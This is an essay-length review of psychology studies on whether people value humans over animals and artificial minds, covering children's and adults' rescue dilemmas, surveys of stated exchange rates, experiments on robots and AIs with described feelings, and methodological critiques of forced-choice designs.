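Children might put humans first less often than adults do because they care less about species, or because they care less about intelligence, and humans are usually more intelligent than animals. In *Becoming Speciesist*, Caviola and colleagues tested this by giving their fairy tale about more and less intelligent monkeys to children aged 6 to 10 and to adults. If only the weight given to intelligence changes with age, children and adults should agree when the person and the monkey are equally intelligent.

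They didn't. The table shows the answers when both were really smart. The article reports averages and standard deviations, but because answers were scored as −1, 0 or 1, the percentages can be calculated from them.

| Group | Saved the person | Couldn't decide | Saved the monkey |
|---|---|---|---|
| 64 American adults | 66% | 31% | 3% |
| 58 American children | 36% | 41% | 22% |
| 91 Spanish adults | 64% | 33% | 3% |
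| 94 Spanish children | 53% | 12% | 35% |

Caviola and colleagues mention that children may be more inclined to treat any two options equally. That might explain the responses of the American children, two-fifths of whom wouldn't choose, but not those of the Spanish children, who were more willing than the adults to choose and saved the monkey ten times as often.

Differences in intelligence may still explain part of the age difference in the United States. On the study's scale from −1 to 1, American adults and children were 0.89 apart when a smart person faced a less smart monkey, which is the realistic case, but only 0.48 apart when both were smart. In Spain the gap hardly changed (0.44 and 0.42). Dilemmas within one species fit this pattern, as American children showed no preference for the smarter of two people, whereas Spanish children favoured the smarter one almost as much as Spanish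 adults did. The American children were nearly two years younger on average (6.7 against 8.5), so this difference may reflect age more than country.

The researchers also considered whether children side with less capable beings because they seem more vulnerable. If so, children should be less willing to save a monkey when it is cleverer. But in both countries, children leaned towards saving a monkey cleverer than any human over a really smart person, with averages of 0.41 and 0.45.

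The Spanish participants also faced dilemmas with one person on one boat and five monkeys on the other. Children's and adults' answers did not differ significantly. When adults chose between a smart person and one monkey that was less smart, 2% saved the monkey. When they chose between the same person and five such monkeys, 36% saved the monkeys and 52% saved the person. At least a third of these adults must have changed their answer because of the number of monkeys, which neither Emil nor Faye would do.

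### Whether children learn to put humans first

Wilks and colleagues suggest that the strong priority adults give to humans is a socially acquired ideology. Children already favour their own group over others in preschool, so an inborn loyalty to humans should also appear by then. But the children in both studies favoured humans only weakly, and the nine-year-olds did so hardly more than the five-year-olds. Young city children mostly meet animals as pets and storybook characters, and many know little about slaughterhouses or laboratories. On this account, they come to believe that humans are special when they learn how adults use animals.

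Children's grasp of number could also explain these results. A child who always picks the fuller boat would save 100 dogs and get a score near zero. This is a real concern because 28 children failed both control questions, one pitting a human against ten plates and the other against ten worms. The researchers excluded them, but 38 children in the final sample had failed one of the two questions. The main results held when these children were excluded too. A preference for larger groups also can't explain why 28% of children saved one dog over one human.

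The Spanish results raise the opposite concern, that children may pay too little attention to numbers. Adults clearly preferred saving five less smart people to saving one really smart person, with an average of 0.53. For children the average was 0.17, which was not significantly different from zero, and with monkeys on both boats it was 0.06. If children don't reliably add up lives within a single species, we can't infer an exchange rate between species from their choices. The finding that children put humans first less often than adults still holds, because it also appears when the choice is between one human and one animal. But the claim that "children value a dog at more than a tenth of a human" assumes that children add up lives, which many of them may not do.

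Familiarity with dogs had a clear effect in Study 1. Children who were regularly around dogs leaned towards the dogs, with an average score of −2.26, while other children averaged 2.40. But familiarity can't explain the difference between children and adults, because more of the adults were regularly around dogs (69% against 45%). Even the adults who were regularly around dogs averaged 9.10, far above the children who had little contact with them. The age difference also held for animals that children rarely meet, such as pigs and monkeys. *Children Value Animals More Than Adults Do* (Paruzel-Czachura et al., 2024) found it again in Poland with dilemmas about dogs and chimpanzees, some of which involved harming one side instead of rescuing it.

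Changing views of animal minds are harder to rule out as an explanation for the age difference. On a four-point scale, children and adults gave humans, dogs and pigs similar ratings for intelligence and for the ability to feel pain, sadness and fear. So children don't seem to favour animals because they think more highly of their minds. But they may use these beliefs differently from adults. Henseler Kozachenko and Piazza found that only adults took sentience into account when judging which animals deserve moral concern, and that younger children cared more than older children and adults about whether an animal was benevolent. When Caviola and colleagues told children that the person and the monkey felt pain equally, they may have controlled for something that matters little to a seven-year-old. A child who thinks monkeys are nicer than people could save the monkey for that reason, without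 having any view about species as such.

Even if all these explanations failed, a preference that appears late need not be learned, since some unlearned traits, such as beards, also appear late. We also don't know that the preference appears late in any individual, because all these studies compare different people of different ages. Today's children may keep their views and grow into adults who put humans first less often than today's adults do. Wilks and colleagues suggest that this kind of generational change may explain why older adults favoured humans over dogs more than younger adults did.

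### Adolescents and meat-eaters

McGuire, Palmer and Faber found that children aged 9 to 11 were less speciesist than people aged 18 to 21 or 29 to 59. If children gradually absorb the adult view, adolescents should fall between children and adults. But in *How Should We Treat Farmed Animals?* (McGuire, Fry and Faber, 2025), the 89 adolescents were more speciesist than the 113 adults. The adolescents also favored worse treatment for farmed animals than the adults did, though the two groups found eating meat equally justified.

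Faunalytics, an animal-advocacy research group, summarizes the study in *Adolescents Are More Speciesist Than Adults*. The researchers suggest that adolescents learn more about where meat comes from while still feeling concern for animals, and some resolve the conflict by deciding that animals matter less. Adults have other justifications, and were more likely to mention humane slaughter or say that eating meat is normal. If this explanation is right, the attitude would still be socially learned in a way, but adolescents would hold it partly to protect their habit of eating meat, and it could weaken again later.

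*Reasoning to Justify Eating Animals Varies With Age* (2025) also reports that adolescents scored 0.62 points higher on speciesism than children, and finds no significant difference between adults and children. The adult result seems to contradict the rescue studies, possibly because the analysis adjusted for whether participants approved of eating animals. If growing up makes people both more speciesist and more comfortable with meat, this adjustment removes part of the change we want to measure.

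Bagus, Thiede and colleagues (2026), in *The association between eating behaviour and moral views on animals*, provide the best evidence that upbringing or habit matters. They gave a German version of the Speciesism Scale to 571 people aged 8 to 74. Among children, meat-eaters and vegetarians (including vegans) had similarly low scores. Scores rose with age among meat-eaters but stayed low among vegetarians. The rise was steepest at around age 17 (plausible range 13.5 to 22.5). Meat-eaters began to accept eating animals earlier, at about 10. If biological maturation alone produced speciesism, it should have appeared in both groups.

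Some of this divergence could arise without anyone changing their mind about animals. If teenagers who already reject speciesism give up meat, average speciesism among the remaining meat-eaters goes up. Bagus and colleagues acknowledge that a single survey can't establish cause. Their method also changed close to the age where they found the steepest rise. People up to 18 answered on paper at school in 2024, while adults were recruited through social media and forums for vegetarians and answered online in 2022. The analysis counted a score of 3 or above as "more speciesist" on a scale whose neutral point is 4, so a 20-year-old meat-eater could count as more speciesist while mildly disagreeing with most of the items.

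Several of these studies propose examining culture next. The samples come from the United States, Poland, Spain, Britain and Germany, where eating meat is normal. A country where most families are vegetarian would be a much better place to test whether children learn the preference, because children there should mature in the same way.

### Asking for the number outright

Surveys can also ask people to state the weight directly instead of inferring it from their choices. For Slate Star Codex's *Cortical Neuron Number Matches Intuitive Perceptions Of Moral Value Across Animals* (2019), the psychiatrist Scott Alexander asked users of the blogging site Tumblr how many of each animal equal one human in moral value. Fifty people who believed that animals have moral value answered, 21 of them vegetarians. A commenter, Tibbar, then repeated the survey with 263 workers on Mechanical Turk, a website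 that pays people for small tasks. Alexander published the results in *Partial Retraction Of Post On Animal Value And Neural Number*, also on Slate Star Codex.

| Animal | Number equal to one human, Mechanical Turk (median) | Number equal to one human, Tumblr (median) | Tumblr figure divided by Mechanical Turk figure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chimpanzee | 2 | 5 | 2.5 |
| Elephant | 1 | 7 | 7 |
| Pig | 5 | 35 | 7 |
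| Cow | 3 | 50 | 17 |
| Chicken | 25 | 500 | 20 |
| Lobster | 60 | 4,000 | 67 |

The two groups ranked the animals in almost the same order, but the paid workers valued a chicken 20 times as highly as Alexander's readers did, and a lobster 67 times as highly. One would expect the reverse, since Alexander had selected readers who cared about animals. He noted that some workers seemed to have typed the same number for every animal to finish quickly. Anyone who typed 1 throughout would be counted as valuing a lobster as much as a human. He also suspected that the workers had thought less about the question than his readers had. Slate Star Codex's *Update To Partial Retraction Of Animal Value And Neuron Number* reports that David Moss of the research organisation Rethink Priorities had re-examined the conflicting results, and in it Alexander partly withdrew his retraction.

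The choice of average matters because the answers vary so widely. In the Tumblr survey they ranged from 1 to what Alexander describes as someone leaning on the 9 key. Suppose five people gave these answers for pigs: 1, 5, 35, 1,000 and 999,999,999. The median is 35 pigs to a human, and the mean is about 200 million. Converting each answer into a weight (1, 1/5, 1/35 and so on) and averaging the weights makes a pig worth about a quarter of a human, or four pigs to one. The median is the most sensible of the three because the size of the largest answer doesn't affect it, and the person who gave that answer may have been trying to express Emil's view in a box that accepts only numbers.

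The format of the question makes at least as much difference. In the boat study, adults' average score for pigs was 12.3. Under the scoring described above, that average is possible only if at least 65% of them saved one human over 100 pigs.

| Question | Who answered | Typical answer | Implied weight of one animal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Save one human or 100 pigs? | 222 workers on Mechanical Turk | At least 65% saved the human | Below 1/100 |
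| How many pigs equal one human? | 263 workers on Mechanical Turk | 5 | 1/5 |
| How many pigs equal one human? | 50 Tumblr users | 35 | 1/35 |
| Save one smart person or five less smart monkeys? | 91 Spanish adults | 52% saved the person | Close to 1/5 |

The pig rows from Mechanical Turk are the most striking, because both samples came from the same website. The typical worker equated five pigs with one human when asked for a number, but most workers let 100 pigs drown to save one human in the question about boats. Careless typing may explain some of this, and the samples may have differed in other ways, but people could also answer both questions sincerely. Carla thinks that humans and pigs have equal value from a neutral standpoint but that she owes her own kind more help, so she could type 1 and still save the human. Emil might type 5 because he had to enter a number, although he would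 never act on it.

The direct question also presupposes an exchange rate, whereas in the boat question people can put humans first at every number without naming a rate. A better study would ask the same people both questions and then show them any conflict between their answers. Someone who had typed 5 and saved the human rather than 100 pigs would have to change one of the answers or explain why they don't conflict.

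## Choosing between humans and artificial minds

When one of the beings in a dilemma runs on a computer, participants may reasonably wonder whether it feels anything, whether someone has a backup, and whether anyone would miss it. They don't need to ask these questions about a dog. *Humans first* described a human and a chimpanzee as having the same mental capacities and checked that participants accepted this. A dilemma that isolates substrate has to do the same for a human and an artificial mind, and also match them on identity, relationships and how permanent their loss would be.

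### A fire with two residents

Suppose a fire breaks out in a building with two residents. Nora is a 40-year-old woman. Iris is a digital mind that engineers made by scanning another 40-year-old woman's brain in such detail that the program works just as the brain did. A firefighter has time to carry out either Nora or the computer that runs Iris.

Gus, a survey respondent, gives similar interests equal weight and doesn't care what anyone is made of. If he thinks a human and an artificial mind are equal in every other respect, he will say that saving either is equally right. The table shows what he will say if one condition fails.

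| Condition that fails | What Gus assumes | Whom he saves |
|---|---|---|
| Equal experience | Iris feels much less than Nora does | Nora |
| Equal identity | A second copy of Iris is running in another city, so she will survive | Nora |
| Equal relationships | Nora has small children, and Iris has never met anyone | Nora |
| Equal permanence | A technician can restore Iris from last night's backup | Nora |
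| Belief in the story | No computer can feel, whatever the survey claims | Nora |
| Equal length of life | Nora has 40 years left, and Iris has 400 | Iris |

Gus saves Nora in five of the six rows without being a substratist.

Small doubts can also combine to have a large effect. Suppose Gus thinks there is a 50% chance that Iris feels anything, and a 50% chance that someone could restore her. If Nora and Iris would each otherwise live another 40 years, Nora would lose 40 years, while Iris's expected loss is 0.5 × 0.5 × 40 = 10 years. Gus would therefore save Nora over three digital minds like Iris. A researcher who assumed that he had neither doubt would conclude that he gives a digital mind less than a third of a human's weight.

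The last row shows how substratism can go undetected when a condition isn't met. Someone who gives each year of a digital life a tenth of the weight of a human year would count Iris's 400 years as equal to Nora's 40, so he would toss a coin and look impartial.

Making all the conditions believable at once is hard. An exact scan of a human brain is probably the best way to persuade participants that Iris feels what Nora feels, but engineers can presumably copy anything they can scan. The survey can add that the scanner broke and the backups failed, but participants would then have to believe that as well.

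A dilemma about pain avoids part of this problem. If Nora and Iris are both in agony for an hour and the firefighter can relieve only one of them, restoring Iris from a backup afterwards wouldn't undo her pain. Their families and remaining years also matter less, but Gus's doubts about whether Iris feels anything matter as much as before.

Even a participant who believed everything they were told might, like Dora, save Nora because she is human. Replacing Nora with a flesh-and-blood alien would also help rule out this motive. Someone loyal to humans might even prefer Iris to the alien, since Iris began as a copy of a human.

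### Sacrificing a robot with feelings

Sari Nijssen, Markus Paulus and colleagues reported an early experiment of this kind in *Saving the Robot or the Human?* (2019). According to *Robot saved, people take the hit* (2019), a press release from LMU, Paulus's university in Munich, participants decided whether to put one individual at risk to save a group of injured people. The individual was a human, a robot that looked human, or a robot that was obviously a machine. In some versions, participants first read a story that presented the robot as compassionate, or as having its own perceptions, experiences and thoughts.

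The more human the robot seemed, the less willing people were to sacrifice it. According to LMU, many participants were ready to sacrifice the injured people to spare a robot with feelings. *Caring About Robots* (2019), a blog post on the research, reports that participants still sacrificed robots more often than humans. It also describes a second experiment, in which stories about a robot's feelings had a larger effect than stories about its agency, meaning its ability to act on its own initiative.

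Choosing to protect the robot does not show that these participants valued it above several people. Many people would refuse to push a man off a bridge to stop a runaway trolley from killing five others. They think it is wrong to kill him, even though they don't think he is worth more than the five. A participant who extends that rule to a robot will refuse to sacrifice it to save several injured people, even if she thinks it matters less than any one of them.

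The more useful comparison is between the robot with feelings and the human in the same position. If participants had fully accepted the story and given the robot the same moral standing as the human, they should have sacrificed the two equally often. A difference could come from substratism, but also from participants doubting the story or assuming that engineers could rebuild the robot.

The story may also have created sympathy just by presenting the robot as an individual. *What is the value of a robot life?* (2019), a press release from Nijssen's university in Nijmegen, describes the people on the other side of the dilemma as "anonymous". A story about one of them might have changed some answers. But sympathy for a familiar character can't be the whole explanation, because a story about agency also introduced the robot and had less effect.

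### Whether people believe that a robot can feel

Most adults assume that robots feel almost nothing. In *Developmental changes in the perceived moral standing of robots*, Reinecke, Wilks and Bloom (2025) told 116 children and 156 American adults about someone who pushes a character named Drew to the ground or calls him a mean name. Drew was a boy for some participants, a robot for others and a toy bear for the rest. Participants rated how much this hurt Drew and how much he could feel anger, fear, hunger and happiness. The researchers coded the answers from 0 (no) to 3 (a lot).

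| Average rating | Boy | Robot | Toy bear |
|---|---|---|---|
| Capacity for feelings, according to adults | 2.63 | 0.34 | 0.29 |
| Capacity for feelings, according to children | 2.50 | 1.75 | 1.25 |
| How much Drew was hurt, according to adults | 2.27 | 0.76 | 0.86 |
| How much Drew was hurt, according to children | 2.78 | 2.40 | 2.04 |

The adults thought that the robot felt about as much as the toy bear. Anyone who believes that will save a human over a robot as readily as they would save a human over a toy, even without any bias.

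Reinecke and colleagues found that children and adults had similar beliefs about the minds of dogs and pigs but very different beliefs about robots' feelings. Older children were more likely to deny that robots have feelings, and they gave robots less moral standing.

Adults rated the harm to the boy about 1.5 points higher than the harm to the robot, but they wanted only about 0.4 points more punishment for the boy's attacker. Perhaps they were judging the attacker's character, or thinking of the robot as somebody's property. In either case, asking how much to punish people who harm robots would be a poor way to measure how much people think the robots themselves matter.

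Reinecke and colleagues didn't tell participants that the robot had a humanlike mind. *Anti-Robot Speciesism* (De Freitas, Castelo and colleagues, 2025) came closer. In its third study, 201 participants saw a photograph of a woman who worked in a health shop. Half read that she was human, and half read that she was a robot of the near future, "completely indistinguishable from humans in every way". Participants rated from 0 to 10 how far she had consciousness, a soul, empathy and the ability to experience meaning. The human averaged 7.01 and the robot 1.72.

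De Freitas and colleagues call this tendency anti-robot speciesism and conclude that people deny robots these qualities simply because robots aren't biological. Their evidence is that participants who saw the woman as less of a living organism also thought she had these qualities to a lesser degree and rated the shop's service lower. But the same people answered all these questions in one sitting, so the pattern doesn't show which belief led to which.

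The description also didn't say that the robot was conscious. It said that such robots would look and move like humans, pass as human in long conversations, and do everything human employees can. Someone could accept all of this and still reasonably think that the robot feels nothing. I know from my own case that at least one brain produces experience, and other people have brains like mine, so they probably have experiences too. But a robot designed to pass as human would talk about its feelings whether or not it had any.

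John Searle argued that a computer could simulate a mind perfectly without having one, just as a simulated storm makes nothing wet. Someone who agrees with Searle would rate the robot in the shop 0 for consciousness, but could give its pain full weight if he became convinced that it felt any. His rating reflects a belief about which materials can produce minds, which is different from giving a mind less weight because of its material.

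De Freitas and colleagues also interviewed people about robots that would match humans in every way. Most interviewees still preferred humans. Many cited biology and said that being a living organism has value in itself, which is close to strict substratism. Interviewees also thought that robots would lack consciousness, a soul or empathy, a reason like Ann's. An experiment could separate these reasons by asking participants who think the robot is conscious whether they would still save the human.

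People's doubts seem open to argument. In another of the studies, 200 participants watched a professor explain either that robots could have conscious minds or that they couldn't, then wrote about why the argument was probably true. Belief that robots could eventually have conscious minds averaged 6.36 out of 10 among those who heard that they could and 3.02 among those who heard that they couldn't. The first group also felt more comfortable with robot staff in shops and restaurants. However, writing in favour of a view may have led some participants to report a belief they didn't hold. Without a third group that saw no video, we also can't tell which argument changed people's minds.

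### When the robot's death is useful

Meat-eaters may play down animals' minds to feel better about eating them, and people could do the same with robots that do dangerous work. De Freitas and colleagues tested this in their sixth study. The 519 participants read about robots that were physically and mentally indistinguishable from humans. Some read only this, some also read that the robots would eventually wear out and die, and others read that people would send the robots into radioactive mines, where they would die early.

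| What participants read about the robots | Grasp of being harmed (0–100) | Moral concern (0–100) |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing more | 47.21 | 51.14 |
| They wear out over time | 48.58 | 49.49 |
| They die in radioactive mines | 40.05 | 35.32 |

The first row matters for anyone writing a dilemma. The text said that the robot was *mentally* indistinguishable from a human. Almost any adult human understands when someone is harming them, so participants who accepted the text should have given ratings near 100. The average was 47, slightly on the side of disagreement, so many participants must have rejected the description or taken it to be about behaviour.

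Participants showed less moral concern for the robots in the mines and rated them as slightly less able to understand harm. De Freitas and colleagues think people deny such robots' minds to avoid discomfort about using them. Their analysis attributes 4.17 points of the 15.8-point fall in concern to the lower ratings for understanding harm, so even if their account is right, it explains only about a quarter of the fall.

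Much of the rest could come from the robots' purpose in the mining story, which is to do work too hazardous for humans. Without them, people might have to do it. One of the moral concern items was the statement that it would be wrong to let the robot die when people could avoid it. A participant could give the same weight to a robot in a mine as to one in a living room and still think it less wrong to let the mining robot die. A version about human miners would help test this, because participants who reason this way should also object less to a human's death when it saves others.

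### Telling people that an AI is sentient

*Mental Models of Autonomy and Sentience Shape Reactions to AI* (Pauketat, Shank and colleagues, 2026) described an AI's feelings much more explicitly. In four experiments, 2,702 Americans read about Corion, an imaginary AI assistant. The sentient Corion had a wide range of moods and felt intense pleasure when a cool breeze came in, while the non-sentient one felt nothing. The autonomous Corion could turn itself on and choose its own goals, and the non-autonomous one could do neither.

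The first experiment varied only autonomy and the second only sentience. The table gives the effects in standard deviations.

| Outcome | Autonomous rather than not | Sentient rather than not |
|---|---|---|
| How sentient Corion seems | 1.30 | 2.91 |
| Support for treating AIs well | 0.44 | 0.24 (not significant) |
| Whether fairness applies to AIs | 0.33 | 0.26 |

The sentience description raised the mean rating of Corion's capacities from 6 to 69 on a 100-point scale. The standard deviation was 26, so a fair number of participants still rated those capacities far below what the text described. Some of those who gave high ratings may only have been repeating the text.

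The effects on moral attitudes were much smaller. The sentient Corion raised agreement that fairness applies to AIs by only about 0.4 points on a seven-point scale. Because the moral questions were about robots and AIs in general, this small effect does not show that people don't care whether an AI can feel. Someone who believed the description of Corion would have no reason to change her mind about other AIs.

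In the study by Pauketat and colleagues, all participants read that Corion's boss blamed it for a mistake and made it work overtime while its colleagues stopped. It would have been better to ask them how wrong this was, and to ask another group the same question about a human assistant in the same story. Comparing the answers would have tested directly whether people object less to the same treatment when the victim is an AI with feelings.

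The third and fourth experiments combined the two descriptions. Pauketat and colleagues report that sentience increased moral consideration more than autonomy did. In the fourth and largest experiment, however, the difference was slight. Sentience raised support for treating AIs well by about 0.28 standard deviations, and autonomy raised it by about 0.24. Participants who read about an AI with both capacities also didn't give AIs in general significantly more consideration than those who read about an AI with only one. The score that stood out was the low one when Corion had neither. Those participants had read a long list of things Corion couldn't do or feel, which may have lowered their concern for AI below its usual level. Testing this would have required a group that read nothing about autonomy or sentience.

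It is also hard to change one belief about an AI without changing others. Participants who read that Corion was sentient rated its autonomy 37 points higher, and those who read that it was autonomous rated its sentience 30 points higher. Telling participants in a rescue dilemma that Iris has feelings may therefore also make her seem more autonomous. This could perhaps make her seem more threatening too, since participants saw more autonomous AI as more harmful in all three experiments that varied autonomy.

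*Subjective Experience in AI Systems* (2025) reviews earlier work and notes that people give more moral consideration to AI with subjective experience, but that the increase is smaller than one might expect. This could be largely because some participants don't believe that the AI has feelings. For example, a 30-point increase among the 40% who believe it, with no increase among the rest, would appear as a 12-point increase overall.

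The AIMS survey provides a rough example. Agreement that AIs deserve respect rose from 56% to 71% when the question specified sentient AI, but only 38% of participants thought that AI could ever be sentient. If the word "sentient" affected only that group's answers, agreement within the group must have risen by about 39 points. The largest possible rise would have been 44 points if 56% of the group already agreed. The modest overall increase could therefore reflect a very large effect among people who think AI could be sentient.

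### Which AI is it worse to harm?

Researchers can avoid the problem of disbelief by describing only what an AI does. In *Which Artificial Intelligences Do People Care About Most?*, Ladak, Harris and Anthis (2024) wrote "expresses emotions" instead of "feels emotions", because some people think that AI can't feel. Their study was a conjoint experiment, in which people choose between options whose features vary at random.

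Each of the 1,163 American participants saw 13 pairs of AIs and chose which AI in each pair would be more morally wrong to harm. The descriptions covered seven features, which the researchers drew at random from a list of 11 for each participant. The levels of each feature were also random, so the researchers could estimate how much each feature changed an AI's chance of being chosen, averaged over the other features. The table shows the change in percentage points compared with an AI that didn't have the feature at all.

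| Feature | Somewhat | To a great extent |
|---|---|---|
| Acts on moral judgements | 11.3 | 23.7 |
| Expresses emotions | 10.1 | 22.1 |
| Recognises emotions | 10.9 | 18.4 |
| Cooperates with humans | 9.9 | 17.6 |
| Tries to avoid damage | 6.7 | 12.2 |
| Communicates in human language | 7.0 | 11.3 |
| Acts autonomously | 6.2 | 10.6 |
| Runs a complex program | 5.5 | 9.1 |

The other three features were body, intelligence and purpose. An AI with a robot-like body was 6.6 points more likely to be chosen than one with no body, and an AI with a human-like body was 15.9 points more likely. Great intelligence added 8.4 points compared with some intelligence. Compared with an AI used for social companionship, an AI was 8.2 points less likely to be chosen if scientists experimented on it, 9.9 points if it worked for a business and 11.5 points if it was used for entertainment.

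For moral judgement, these numbers mean that AIs at the three levels had roughly a 38%, 50% and 62% chance of being chosen. This is because participants had to choose one AI from each pair, which makes the average chance 50%, and the three levels appeared about equally often. An AI that acts on moral judgements was the likelier choice, but participants still rejected it nearly two times in five.

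The format can't show whether people care about any of these AIs. Someone who thinks harming a computer program is never wrong still has to pick one from each pair, and may pick the one that seems more like a person. Her answers would then produce a ranking of the AIs even though she thinks none of them matter.

Ladak and colleagues emphasise that four of the five strongest features are prosocial, meaning they help an AI get along with people. They suggest that people see AI as a threat and give it moral consideration only if it seems well-intentioned. This would clearly depart from equal consideration of interests, since an uncooperative AI's pain would hurt just as much. But expressing emotions is also the most obvious sign of having them, and participants may have thought that an AI capable of moral judgement must have a rich mind. The effect of cooperation is the best evidence for the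 researchers' explanation, because a simple machine with no feelings can cooperate.

Every AI in the experiment was artificial, but a human-like body made one 9.3 points more likely to be chosen than a robot-like body did, so substratism can't explain the effect. Some participants may have imagined living skin, but nothing in the description suggested it. People may have a bias towards things that look human, whatever they are made of. This bias could also affect dilemmas between a human and a chatbot, because the human has a human body as well as a biological brain. De Freitas and colleagues avoided this problem by using the same photograph for the human and the robot.

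Participants may instead have inferred that an AI with a human-like body feels more. Ladak and colleagues think this is less likely because the descriptions included other signs of a mind, such as expressing emotions and avoiding damage. However, each participant saw only seven of the 11 features. Of those who saw the body feature, 60% also saw emotion expression, and only a third saw both emotion expression and damage avoidance. The rest had to guess at least one of these, and the body was an obvious clue. The data are public, so someone could check whether the body mattered less to participants who also saw the other two features.

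Having a body also changes how an AI can be harmed, so participants might have imagined kicking an AI with a body and deleting one without. Ladak and colleagues asked 20 new people to explain their choices, and these people mostly mentioned the AIs themselves rather than particular ways of harming them. Almost half said they had chosen AIs whose features made them seem more human.

### Sparing an AI that people think can't suffer

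The choices described above were all hypothetical, but in the experiment behind *Moral Concern for AI*, 498 Americans played a game with GPT-4o, a language model made by OpenAI. In each of three rounds, they could earn a small bonus by harming the AI, which then vividly acted out suffering. If they refrained, it thanked them. Most participants doubted that AIs can suffer, but the average participant harmed it in only 1.4 of the three rounds. In *Reluctance to Harm AI*, a similar experiment with 394 participants, the average was 1.8 rounds.

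Doubt about AI feelings can make an unbiased person look like a substratist. These results show that someone can also spare an AI, and so look concerned for it, while believing that it has no feelings. The same may be true of some participants who refused to sacrifice a robot after a touching story about its feelings.

Ratings of AI show a similar pattern. In *Robots, Chatbots, Self-Driving Cars* (Ladak, Loughnan and colleagues, 2025), 975 participants rated 26 entities, including many AIs. They rated the AIs low on sensing and feeling, but somewhat higher on whether people can treat them rightly or wrongly.

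Older participants in the game were more reluctant to harm the AI, although Pauketat and Anthis had found that older generations excluded AI from moral consideration more than younger ones did. The samples were different, but the contrast suggests that people's general opinions about AI may poorly predict how they treat a chatbot that begs them to stop.

Some participants may have given up the small bonus to spare themselves rather than the AI, since reading a long description of agony is unpleasant even when you know that it is fiction. If this was the main reason, people should harm the AI much more often when they know that it won't reply. Participants who scored higher on psychopathy were more willing to harm it, but this doesn't distinguish the two motives, since they may be less upset by such descriptions as well as less concerned about the victim.

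## What a rescue choice leaves out

The motive behind a choice is just as hard to identify in rescue dilemmas about humans and animals, even when participants fully accept the story's description of both minds. A participant's answer shows which patient she gave the medicine to, but not how close the decision was, why she made it, whether she would also kill one patient to save the other, or what she would do if both were real.

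### Room for a neutral answer

Schenk and colleagues object that forced-choice dilemmas are zero-sum, so a participant can help one being only by abandoning the other. Someone who thinks a human and a pig matter equally still has to pick one, and either choice counts as favouring a species.

A dilemma with only two answers can make impartial people look partial. Suppose 60% of participants favour the human over the pig, and the other 40% are impartial and pick at random. The human then gets 80% of the choices, and half of the impartial people look as if they prefer the pig. Asking more questions helps somewhat, because a person who picks at random will choose the human in all six of six dilemmas only once in 64 times. But it may not help if an impartial person has a habit, such as always choosing whoever the question names first.

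A neutral answer solves most of the problem, but not all studies offer one. The boat studies offered "can't decide", and most of the dilemmas in *Humans first* offered "equally right" or a coin flip, but its Study 3a made participants pick a group.

In Study 1a, 67% of participants chose the neutral answer for two humans of different mental capacity, and 51% chose it for two chimpanzees who also differed in mental capacity. The same people, using the same seven-point scale, chose it only about 20% of the time when the choice was between a human and a chimpanzee of equal capacity. Impartial participants could therefore say they were impartial, so the lack of a neutral option doesn't explain the majority for the human.

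The wording of the neutral answer matters too. "Equally right" expresses a moral view, and "can't decide" may express the same view or mean that the participant is confused or upset. A person might choose a coin flip because it gives both beings a fair chance, even if she thinks one matters slightly more. Offering "equally right" and "I don't know" as separate answers would be better.

Schenk and colleagues also point out that people can usually care about humans and animals at the same time, and a midpoint doesn't address this. Someone who carries a child out of a fire before a dog may spend every weekend working at a dog shelter. Dilemmas about scarce help are still useful, because Singer's principle is about how to weigh interests, and it is easy to say that all interests count equally until two of them conflict.

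### Order and distance

A single rescue choice shows which of two beings a person values more, but not how much more. Suppose Hana thinks a chimpanzee's life matters 99% as much as a human's, so species decides her choice only when other considerations are nearly equal, and Jonas thinks chimpanzees don't matter at all. If each can give medicine to either a human or a chimpanzee, both will choose the human.

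The seven-point scale doesn't separate them either, because its ends are labelled "definitely", which describes confidence. Most people are certain that 101 is more than 100, and Hana can be just as certain that the human comes first. When the human and the chimpanzee in Study 1a both had higher capacity, the average answer was 2.05, which is close to "definitely the human". This indicates that participants were fairly sure of the order, but it is weak evidence of how much they thought the chimpanzee's life was worth.

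*Humans first* acknowledges part of this. It uses "value" for any kind of higher moral status, whether that means more weight in a cost–benefit calculation, rights that take precedence, or a stronger duty to help. But it begins by presenting the rescue of a human before a cat, the meat in our fridges and painful animal experiments as expressions of one view. Hana's view explains only the rescue. A tie-breaker can't justify killing a pig for dinner, because the pig's life and the pleasure of the meal aren't close to a tie. Most practical questions about animals depend more on how far humans rank above them than on the ranking itself.

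Researchers can estimate the distance by varying the number of animals, but this fails for participants who refuse to add up lives. Varying the chance of success instead avoids this problem. Suppose the medicine is certain to cure the chimpanzee but may not cure the human. The table shows what Hana, Jonas and Ben would do, where Ben here gives a chimpanzee's life half the weight of a human's.

| Human's chance of recovery | Hana (weight 0.99) | Ben (weight 0.5) | Jonas (weight 0) |
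|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | Human | Human | Human |
| 95% | Chimpanzee | Human | Human |
| 40% | Chimpanzee | Chimpanzee | Human |

A person who maximises expected value switches to saving the chimpanzee when the human's chance of being saved falls below the weight she gives the chimpanzee relative to the human. There is only one life on each side, so she never has to compare one death with several deaths added together.

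This method can mislead because many people handle probabilities badly. Emil, who puts one human before any number of dogs, might also put a human with a one-in-a-thousand chance of recovery before a dog that would certainly recover, and the researcher would mistake him for Jonas. She could tell them apart by asking whether they would treat a dog when only the dog is ill and there is plenty of medicine. Emil would treat it, but Jonas would see no reason to. Non-competing questions like this one, which Schenk and colleagues recommend, therefore also help to measure distance.

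### Usefulness, relatives, law and blame

A participant may save a being for reasons that have little to do with its moral worth. Schenk and colleagues give the example of someone who saves a pig because it is useful as food. A researcher would count this choice as concern for the pig.

People may also have other reasons to save the human. Suppose Ann thinks that a human and a chimpanzee would each lose 100 units of wellbeing by dying, and that the human's parents and friends would lose another 40. She saves the human because that prevents a loss of 140 units rather than 100, and she has counted every interest equally. (Chimpanzees have companions too, but a participant may not think of them.) Someone else might save the human to avoid breaking the law, since in France and Germany it can be a crime not to help a person in danger.

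Expected blame is probably the hardest of these to exclude. *Humans first* remarks that most of us would find it unintelligible if a rescuer carried a cat out of a burning building when he could have saved a person. Someone who valued the two equally might therefore save the person to avoid blame from onlookers. Survey participants have no onlookers, but they may still give answers that fit how they want to be seen. Białek, Turpin and Fugelsang (2019) note that people harshly judge anyone who would sacrifice one person to save several, so participants have some reason to think that their answers to moral dilemmas affect their reputations.

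Participants in Study 1a judged whom one should save "from an ethical perspective". This wording discourages answers based on fear of prosecution, but not answers based on grief, because the suffering of relatives is an ethical reason. Changing the rescuer's species, as in Study 3b, controls for grief in the same way as for lifespan, because the human's family would mourn him whoever failed to save him. But it doesn't control for blame, because a human rescuer would answer to other humans and an Atlan to other Atlans. Some of the apparent relativism may therefore come from participants imagining how each rescuer's own species would blame them.

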